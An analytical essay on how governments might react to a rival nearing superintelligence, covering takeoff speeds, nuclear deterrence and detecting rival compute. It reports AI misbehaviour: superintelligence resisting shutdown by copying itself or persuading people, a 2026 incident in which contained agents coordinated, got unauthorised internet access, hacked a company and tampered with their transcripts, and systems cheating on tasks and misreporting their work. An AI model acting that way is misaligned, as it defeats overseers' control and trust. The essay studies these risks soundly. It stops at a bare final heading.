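# How states might respond to a rival approaching superintelligence

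## What takeoff speed means for governments

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. If one country came close to building it, other governments would have reason to fear what that country could do with it, or what the system might do by itself. They could attack or sabotage the project, cut off its supplies, race to catch up, or bargain. Their options would depend a great deal on how long the final stage of development took. If it took ten years, a government could try to negotiate a treaty, and could rebuild its own research programme if the talks failed, but if it took an afternoon, a government could do very little that it had not already planned.

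Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Timelines have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it is already here. Superintelligence would be well beyond AGI, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice (Rendall et al., 2026).

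Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. How long takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts, so someone can think AGI is fifty years away and still expect takeoff to last a month.

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. The mathematician Irving John Good described the idea in 1965, in a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reproduces. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it might not, because each improvement could be harder to find than the one before. Whether AI's skill would increase faster than the difficulty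 is an empirical question.

### How much time each speed leaves

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration into slow, moderate and fast in *Superintelligence* (2014). By his definition, a takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches the intellect of an ordinary adult with the usual books and computers. It ends when a system vastly surpasses humanity's combined intellect.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. The news gets out, and governments have time to argue, try policies and replace the ones that fail. They can train experts and set up surveillance of AI research. States that fear an arms race can negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. Bostrom expected most preparations made before the takeoff to become obsolete as better ones became apparent.

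A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and could be over before anyone outside the project noticed anything unusual. At the slower end of that range, a leader might manage one simple action, comparable to opening the nuclear briefcase, but only if someone had prepared it in advance. There would be no time to deliberate or negotiate.

A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. Other states would probably have time to notice it, although a small group of insiders might keep the work secret. States that noticed would have some chance to act, but little time to analyse the situation, compare approaches or solve hard coordination problems. Bostrom thought states could not build new institutions in time and would have to use existing ones. That seems right for a takeoff of four months but too pessimistic for one of six years, so the prospects for diplomacy depend heavily on where in this range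 the takeoff falls.

Bostrom himself doubted that takeoff would be slow. He reasoned from a simple relation, which also appears in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Optimization power would probably rise during a takeoff, since success attracts money and the system begins to contribute. Recalcitrance might fall around the human level. Past what Bostrom called the crossover, the system would contribute more to its own improvement than all the people working on it.

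In his worked example, a system's capability, *I*, doubles every 18 months under a constant human effort, *c*, while recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals the human effort, and growth then follows d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capability reaches a thousand times its level at the crossover after 17.9 months and, on paper, infinity at 18, though physical limits would stop growth before that.

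Bostrom offered this as an illustration, and other assumptions give other curves. But the shape of this curve matters to a government watching from outside, because even a takeoff of moderate length can leave nearly all of the visible change to the end. Solving the same equation for intermediate points gives a tenfold gain after about fifteen and a half months, so the remaining hundredfold gain arrives in roughly the last ten weeks.

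### What Bostrom expected governments to do

Bostrom thought the major intelligence agencies would probably start to watch groups and individuals doing relevant work once prestigious scientists widely believed that superintelligence might be imminent. A government would likely nationalise any project on its own territory that it thought close to takeoff, and might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. A powerful state might try to acquire foreign projects through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or military conquest. It might destroy those it could not acquire, especially if the host country lacked an effective deterrent. Bostrom also allowed for a gentler outcome in which strong international institutions take control of promising projects.

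Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, finds the passage on monitoring and nationalisation politically naive, partly because it treats technology firms as if they were not already part of the national security apparatus. The objection has some force against the prediction that states would take over firms at home, since a state that already buys from its AI firms and relies on them may get most of the control it wants without formal nationalisation. The objection is weaker against the predictions about foreign states, because a firm's close ties to its own government would, if anything, make it look more threatening from abroad.

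Bostrom also hedged, noting that intelligence agencies could miss the signs and leaders could ignore a correct warning. He pointed to the atomic bomb. A handful of physicists had to reach Albert Einstein through one another and get him to sign a letter to President Roosevelt before the American government looked into it.

Some of Bostrom's premises now look dated. He supposed that AI research needs only a personal computer, which would make it hard to monitor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading companies of 2026 are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Projects on that scale are not hard to find, even if an outsider would struggle to judge how far along they are. The scientific belief that Bostrom treated as the trigger is also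 nearly in place. The 2026 paper urges the highest levels of government to treat preparation for an intelligence explosion as an urgent priority, and its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, along with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The expected speed of takeoff also affects when a state would use these measures. In a slow takeoff, a state can wait for evidence that takeoff has begun before it spies on a project or seizes it. In a fast one, as Bostrom noted, an outsider could intervene only before the onset, because it believed a project was getting close. A government that expects a fast takeoff therefore has to act on a forecast, and the faster the takeoff it expects, the less evidence it will have.

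### What could not be undone

Governments misjudge rivals often and usually get another chance. With superintelligence they might not, and there are two separate reasons why.

A rival's lead might become impossible to close. Chan and colleagues observe that the existing checks between states work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, and that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. That state would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep its position. The states behind would reach the point of no return when the last measure that could have closed the gap stopped working, which could happen well before the leader used or even revealed its new power.

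The other possibility is AI that humans can no longer control. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't achieve that goal while off. It could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running. In their view, people would have a chance to stop such a system only before it became superintelligent. Experts disagree about whether developers would spot the problem in time. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043.

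Chan and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board. The agents obtained unauthorised internet access, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Investigators could reconstruct the episode afterwards, so it falls far short of a permanent loss of control, but it is evidence that a leading developer's containment can fail.

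A permanent lead in AI is good for the leader and bad for the states behind it. Uncontrollable AI is bad for everyone, so the leader also has a reason to slow down. A foreign government may fear both, and a policy that reduces one danger can increase the other. For example, a lagging state that races to catch up has less time to make its own systems safe.

### AI's part in AI research in late 2026

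Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when AI reaches the general human level, and the abilities of current systems remain uneven. Chan and colleagues think AI research and development (R&D) may well be automated before most other work, so an intelligence explosion could begin before AI reaches that level. AI R&D is mostly digital, its success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own workflows.

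AI's share of the developers' work has risen steeply, according to their own figures, which the same researchers collect. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its R&D work that AI completed autonomously, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says AI assists in practically all parts of the company, and Google says it assists in almost all work that involves writing code. The best systems across the field now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023.

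These numbers need care because the companies hold most of the underlying data, and their reporting is incomplete and uneven. Writing code also doesn't always mean making progress. The systems still cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

Whether the process feeds on itself is a further question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if nothing else grew, with no additional researchers and no additional computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research yields better algorithms. Three quantities set the strength of that loop:

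- how much algorithmic progress extra research effort buys, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find
- how much effective research effort a gain in capability adds
- how much capability a gain in algorithmic efficiency brings

Each of the three numbers is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If their product is above 1, growth speeds up by itself. If it is below 1, growth fades unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

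From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if a one-unit gain in capability, on an index that combines many benchmark scores, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so AI is helping to build AI, but not enough to sustain the loop. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it rests on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. They also find that the return has increased recently, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Some forecasters go further. The AI Futures Project titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

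Chan and colleagues estimate how quickly AI might progress after AI research is fully automated. Their estimate depends mainly on the return to research effort, *r*. If *r* is above 1, the growing supply of AI research labour outpaces diminishing returns and progress accelerates. They cite historical estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks.

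Several constraints might well slow a takeoff. Experiments use scarce computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. The length of training runs is the best reason to doubt a fast takeoff, since a developer that must wait three months for each new model cannot go through several generations in a weekend. But developers can also improve a model repeatedly after its main training run, and nobody knows how far that would go. The evidence therefore makes a fast takeoff unlikely but does not rule it out.

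A moderate takeoff best fits the estimates for full automation. A slow one is still quite possible if the loop stays below its threshold, or if progress keeps depending on more computing power, because electricity and capital could limit how fast computing power grows.

Cunningham and colleagues raise another possibility that Bostrom's three speeds do not cover. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms without improving as much in the broader abilities that matter to an economy. Inside the company developing it, this would look like the start of a takeoff, with machines writing most of the code and doing much of the research. But the country hosting the company would gain far less power than a rival would fear from seeing those figures.

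## Whether a lead in AI could become a decisive advantage

A country can be far ahead of a rival and still be unable to dominate it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gave the example of the United States and Russia in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are much stronger. But when an issue matters enough to Russian leaders, the United States has limited leverage over them, because they can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. The main dispute about superintelligence and military power is whether a lead in AI could overcome this kind of nuclear deterrence.

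### What makes an advantage decisive

Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define it strictly, requiring that the leader prevail across all levers of power and that no rival ever catch up. They take this definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates.

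Some advantages don't last. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Other advantages are too dangerous to use. A leading state that could win a war but would lose several of its own cities doesn't meet Patell and Guest's standard, which requires the expected harm from retaliation to fall below a disastrous level.

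Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his essay *Situational Awareness*, in which he argues that a lead of only months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. He expects militaries without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed within years, even if they have nuclear weapons. He is right only if a few months' lead produces a very large gap in capability and that gap gives the leader power over a nuclear-armed state.

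### How large a six-month lead would be

Suppose two states follow the same exponential path, one of them six months behind the other. The leader's capability, as a multiple of the follower's, is:

Capability ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If one state is six months ahead of another and capability doubles every 12 months in both, the leader's capability is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times its rival's. With a doubling time of three months the ratio is 4, and with a doubling time of one month it is 64. A six-month lead can therefore be minor or enormous, depending on how fast both states are progressing.

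The gap can also open quickly. Suppose capability doubles every 12 months in both states, with the follower six months behind, until each reaches a stage at which it doubles every month. By the time the follower reaches that stage, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's has climbed from 1.4 to 64. If progress later returns to its old pace for both, the ratio drops back to 1.4 within six months of the leader's slowdown. On these assumptions, a temporary burst of progress gives a temporary advantage, and to make it last the leader would have to do something irreversible before the follower went through the same burst.

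Another way to measure the lead is in years of ordinary research. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have deployed. At that pace, a six-month lead equals five years of research at the old rate. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for slightly less time than that, and it did not gain control of the world.

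The calculation assumes that the follower stays exactly six months behind, but the follower might steal the leader's model and arrive sooner, or run short of chips and never arrive. It also assumes steady exponential growth, with no diminishing returns to research. Finally, it treats capability as a single number, and there's no reason to think that an AI 64 times as capable on some index would make an army 64 times as strong. Sixty-four times as much research effort might yield only a few more useful discoveries if experiments take as long to run as before.

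But a small difference in capability could also have a disproportionate effect. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning depth, which is how many decisions ahead a system can reliably evaluate. Some military situations are traps, in which an attractive move turns out badly only several steps later. If one side can see just far enough ahead to spot the trap and the other can't, the first side can exploit it every time. So a government can learn little about how much danger it is in from the ratio alone.

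### Weapons that someone has to build

Karl Mueller, a defence analyst and a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), sorts the powers that enthusiasts expect from AGI into four groups:

- military and cyber offence that no other state could resist
- defences that would make the leader invulnerable, above all to a large nuclear strike
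- economic growth explosive enough to transform the balance of power
- information tools that could manipulate a rival's political system

These powers need very different things. Pimpale points out that a cyberweapon needs only a computer, whereas a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. New missiles, drones and satellites need factories as well as good designs. James Fearon, a political scientist who writes in the same collection as Mueller, stresses the thousands of small decisions between an idea and a working military capability. Firms have to set up production, officers have to retrain units, and people with conflicting interests have to agree. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country makes its defence industry radically more efficient, which depends on its government and society as much as on its AI.

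Officials who have run military organisations tend to agree. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect of AI depends mainly on how well a military absorbs it. He compared a military that can't absorb it to a person with a wired jaw sitting in front of a feast. The objection is strong for a lead of six months but weakens as the lead grows, partly because AI could take over much of the engineering, planning and paperwork that slows procurement.

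Better conventional weapons could still win wars. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He expects that the first states to exploit AI on the battlefield will have similar opportunities against opponents without nuclear weapons, or over territory that a nuclear power doesn't regard as vital. He guesses that AI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground, which better surveillance makes more dangerous.

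Cyber operations need the least construction, so they could be the fastest way to turn a short lead into power. Fearon thinks that if both sides can penetrate each other's systems, neither can trust its own equipment to work, which might discourage both from starting a war. The danger is that one state could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its opponent's communications, which would give it a great advantage on the battlefield, at least in the short run. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic.

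### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A nuclear-armed state deters attack with its second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy for the 80,000 Hours interview, lists three ways an attacker could take that ability away. It could destroy the whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry launch orders. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop any retaliation.

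Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy. They move quietly through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and background noise masks most of the sound they make. Some have collided because neither crew knew the other was there. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, with underwater drones covering areas the other sensors miss. But the defender can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers and protect its submarines in waters close to home. Winter-Levy points out that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one would risk devastating retaliation.

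The attacker needs everything to work. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would destroy all 100 only about 37% of the time. A breakthrough that revealed every launcher at once would improve those odds, but nobody could rehearse the attack against the real target. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the probability of success for an operation with so many untested steps. According to a summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a strike that destroyed 95% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would still leave enough to do the United States enormous damage.

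Attacking the command networks looks easier, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the networks recovered. States already keep nuclear systems partly separate from outside networks. They could separate them more strictly and authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper. Some have arranged for retaliation even if an attack cuts off their leaders, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system.

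An opponent can respond to missile defence in even more ways. It can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or stop relying on missiles. Fearon suggests that a frightened state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or hide them on the seabed, and he observes that governments have never managed to stop drug smuggling.

Fearon admits that these arguments fail if AI can do anything at all. For example, he offers no countermeasure to an AI that could brainwash the officers who control the weapons. But he argues that some limits don't depend on intelligence. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a route of attack, an AI has no basis for predicting the route, however intelligent it is. I think this is the best reason to doubt that superintelligence would make a first strike safe, because the attacker's main difficulty is missing information,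 which more intelligence can't always supply.

The most detailed case on the other side, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. It depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the leading state's costs of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, while its rival's costs stayed the same. The leading state could then afford radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which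 might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make political leaders less reluctant to order one.

Pimpale supports the cost estimate with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. Most of that is office work that AI might take over. But even if AI did all of it at no cost, production costs would remain, and they make up 31% to 51% of spending. For total costs to fall tenfold, production costs would also have to drop by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that they could, because design and testing account for most of the price of many components, but his figures don't establish this.

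His example of missile defence also requires a larger fall in cost than he forecasts. He imagines the price of an interceptor falling from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile. A much richer country might accept spending as much on each interceptor as its rival spends on each missile, but the rival could look for ways round the defences instead of buying more missiles.

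Time may matter more than cost. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their retaliatory forces, and that automated military research could change that. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, likewise reports that a very fast takeoff could leave the lagging state vulnerable until it adapted. If takeoff lasts years, the lagging state seems to have the easier task, because it needs to keep only a few weapons hidden, while the leader has to build and launch a system that finds or stops all of them.

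Patell and Guest report that Coates concludes technical conditions make a decisive strategic advantage unlikely, even if only one country has powerful AI. The arguments about nuclear forces support that conclusion for a short lead over a well-prepared nuclear power. They support it much less for a lead of many years, or for a lead over a state whose weapons are kept in a few known places.

### Growth and persuasion

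AI could also give a country an advantage by making it much richer. Pruet and colleagues cite a model from Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which AI doubles world productivity in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times as large as the biggest so far. If most of that growth went to one country, it would soon be far richer than the rest.

Before nuclear weapons, a larger economy would have given a state a decisive advantage, because it could buy a larger army. Fearon uses North Korea to show that this no longer holds. It has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weak state that cares more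 about the outcome can therefore hold off a strong one.

This argument is convincing about invasion, Fearon's main subject, but a very rich country has other ways to get what it wants. It could draw away its rival's allies, set the terms of trade and dominate every new industry. The lagging state might not consider any one of these steps worth a nuclear threat, yet after a decade it could have little influence left. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons of their own. A leader could dominate them without defeating Russia or China, which would give it a great deal of power but not a decisive strategic advantage.

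Mass persuasion is the most speculative route. An AI that could make large majorities believe whatever its owner wanted would give that owner almost unlimited power, and nuclear weapons would be no defence against it. Fearon considers this fanciful and expects AI-driven propaganda to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, as social media already has. That could weaken a rival state without giving the leading state control over it.

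### The leader in control, and the leader out of control

A lagging state may also fear that the leading state will lose control of the AI it builds. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers a scenario in which an American superintelligence escapes control and disempowers both the United States and China. This outcome would be no better for China than American dominance.

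Racing to catch up would guard a lagging state against domination but reduce safety. Safety research has the opposite effects, because better methods of control reduce the chance of a disaster that harms everyone but also make the leader's AI more useful as an instrument of power. A lagging state that mainly fears domination might therefore be alarmed by a rival's success in AI safety.

Nuclear deterrence also offers less protection against an uncontrolled AI, because it works on leaders who don't want to lose their cities, and an AI might not care about that. The AI would still depend on data centres and power stations, at least at first, so a threat to destroy them might have some effect, but nobody has experience of deterring such an opponent. Fearon's argument that deterrence will last is about states, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their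 own.

A state could lose control of its AI without a large lead, even if it were level with its rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that people who want America to race because superintelligence would bring decisive military power should, by the same reasoning, expect the race to raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control. The argument applies most strongly to people who expect very rapid progress, since that would leave the least time to test whether a system was safe.

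### What a government believes

Governments act on their beliefs about a rival's AI, which may be wrong. Mueller argues that decision-makers' expectations matter more for stability than how close anyone actually is to AGI or what it would do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the mere impression that an adversary can locate nuclear forces could weaken deterrence. Leaders who think their missiles are vulnerable have a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if the missiles are safe.

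Even a small chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage can justify a military buildup. If a government considers the loss of its independence fifty times as bad as the cost of a larger arsenal, and the larger arsenal would remove the danger, it should build the arsenal as soon as it puts the chance of a rival's decisive advantage above 2%. The spending would therefore make sense even if the government's own experts were 95% sure that the danger was imaginary.

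Something like this has already happened with missile defence. The United States has never had a system that could stop a full-scale Russian attack, but Fearon reports that Russian worries about American defences appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Moscow may have been planning for future improvements in those defences. Pimpale expects that if major powers come to believe that AI may undermine their deterrents, they will likewise expand their arsenals and shorten the time allowed for a launch decision long before anyone completes a system that could disarm them.

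AI is especially easy to misjudge. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could assess the same systems and each expect to win a war. Outsiders may also mistake a company's achievement for a state's. DeepMind, a company owned by Google's parent, built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers then consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power, according to a 2025 study that Patell and Guest quote.

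Public statements add to the impression. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Even if officials in Beijing found Fearon's argument persuasive, they would still have to consider whether American officials did too.

Uncertainty can also make a rival feel less threatened. Patell and Guest observe that a foreign government may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use one to destroy other states. The foreign government may also expect any American lead to be temporary. Each doubt makes the danger seem smaller, and a government with enough of them might decide to wait.

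## How a state could tell that a rival is close

A government that decides to wait will want to know when to stop. Analysts cannot directly measure how far a rival is from superintelligence, so they have to infer it from what they can see, such as buildings and published models, and from what their spies find out. They can learn a good deal from the visible evidence about a rival's computing power, but much less about how the rival is using it.

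### What shows from outside

The biggest AI data centres are hard to hide. Commercial satellite images show their main halls, electrical substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Images taken over time show how far construction has got, and those of the bare foundations may reveal how many rows of computers a building will hold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a site's power by counting its cooling units and fans, since the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Analysts can sometimes also tell whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites the blur of moving fans and the cars parked at the entrances as evidence that two buildings are working.

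These estimates are rough. For Colossus, the data centre in Memphis that belongs to the AI company xAI, Epoch's method gives between 200 and 500 megawatts, and the published figure is 300. But outside observers can also correct the official account. In 2025 a chartered aircraft photographed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had been offered permits for only 15.

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts one Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and projects 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028. It names Google DeepMind as the user, but marks this as "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as saying that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it or how much, because AI companies often rent computers from other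 firms under secret terms. A foreign analyst could therefore know a site's computing power fairly well without knowing whether it was being used to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

Chip sales are another source of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

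Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what an observer would see at three sizes if the owner made no effort to hide anything:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers far too large for the building | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much lower |
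| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with no noticeable outside cooling | Very low |

The figure of 10,000 is based on a single study of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but an owner who tried to hide a site might succeed with a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to keep secret.

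How much training a secret site could do depends on how long it runs. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's rated speed. Then 10,000 chips would complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about a month, but would need almost eight years for a run of 10^27. With 100,000 chips, the larger run would take nine or ten months.

Hiding a site that big would take time as well as money. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, but that constant repairs would make this sensible only if secrecy mattered more than cost or performance. Technicians could reach an underground site much more easily. A state in a close race would probably still build its main sites in the open, because the delay from hiding them could make it lose.

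### What stays inside the company

Outsiders can test published models, and leading Chinese firms increasingly release models that anyone can download. But these tests establish only a minimum for a company's capabilities, since it may have a better model that it hasn't released.

An outsider can also follow a company's job advertisements, see which specialists it hires and notice when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. He was right, but AI researchers also commonly stop publishing to protect trade secrets.

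Some companies announce what they are trying to do. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These statements show that Chinese developers are interested in automating their research, but not how far they have got. A company may also exaggerate to impress investors.

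A government generally needs spies or a leak to learn about unreleased models, new algorithms or how much of the research is done by AI. The last of these would be the best indicator of whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Anthropic publishes an estimate of the share of its research that AI completes autonomously, but a foreign government can't check the figure, and the company could stop publishing it at any time.

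A count of a rival's chips can be a misleading measure of its progress in AI. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less and needed far less hardware than leading American models. Its developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to a report quoted in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025).

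### Cold War mistakes

Intelligence agencies have seriously overestimated and seriously underestimated rivals' weapons. In the summer of 1949, American analysts knew that the Soviet Union wanted an atomic bomb, but the CIA judged mid-1953 the most likely date for its first test. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The United States learned of the test within weeks because its aircraft picked up radioactive debris. A laboratory that built a superintelligence might give off no such signal.

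The intelligence failure over biological weapons lasted much longer. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them, then secretly expanded its programme, partly inside institutes that appeared to do civilian research. Western governments were suspicious but did not recognise the programme's scale for years. They learned most of what they knew from insiders, including Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who emigrated a few years later.

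The Americans made the opposite mistake with missiles, overestimating the Soviet force. In the late 1950s they predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

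Governments could use satellites to assess a rival's missiles because launch sites are large and have a recognisable shape. Data centres are also large and recognisable. Algorithms and automated research are harder to assess, as the biological weapons programme was, because the same laboratory and staff could be doing either harmless or dangerous work. A government could therefore count a rival's chips correctly and still misjudge how close the rival was.

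### How often an alarm would be false

Suppose analysts believe there is a 10% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. They have a warning indicator, perhaps a combination of power use, chip purchases and researchers' silence. If the rival is close, the indicator gives an alarm 80% of the time. If the rival isn't close, it still gives one 20% of the time. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the rival is close is:

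(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

In 100 such situations, the rival would be close in 10, and the alarm would sound in 8 of those. It would also sound in 18 of the 90 situations where the rival isn't close. A government that attacked at every alarm would attack 26 times, and 18 of those attacks would be mistakes.

The answer depends heavily on what the analysts believed beforehand. If they had put the probability at 1%, the alarm would raise it to only about 4%, but if they had put it at 50%, it would rise to 80%. Two agencies could therefore agree about the evidence and still give their leaders opposite advice.

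If a second indicator of the same quality were independent of the first, alarms from both would raise the probability from 10% to 64%. But real indicators are rarely independent. A new data centre for ordinary cloud services would also increase a company's power use, chip purchases and hiring, so alarms from all three might be little stronger evidence than an alarm from one.

Checking the indicator repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If analysts checked it every month, and each month's result were independent, they would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing was happening.

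### Whether poor observation defeats deterrence

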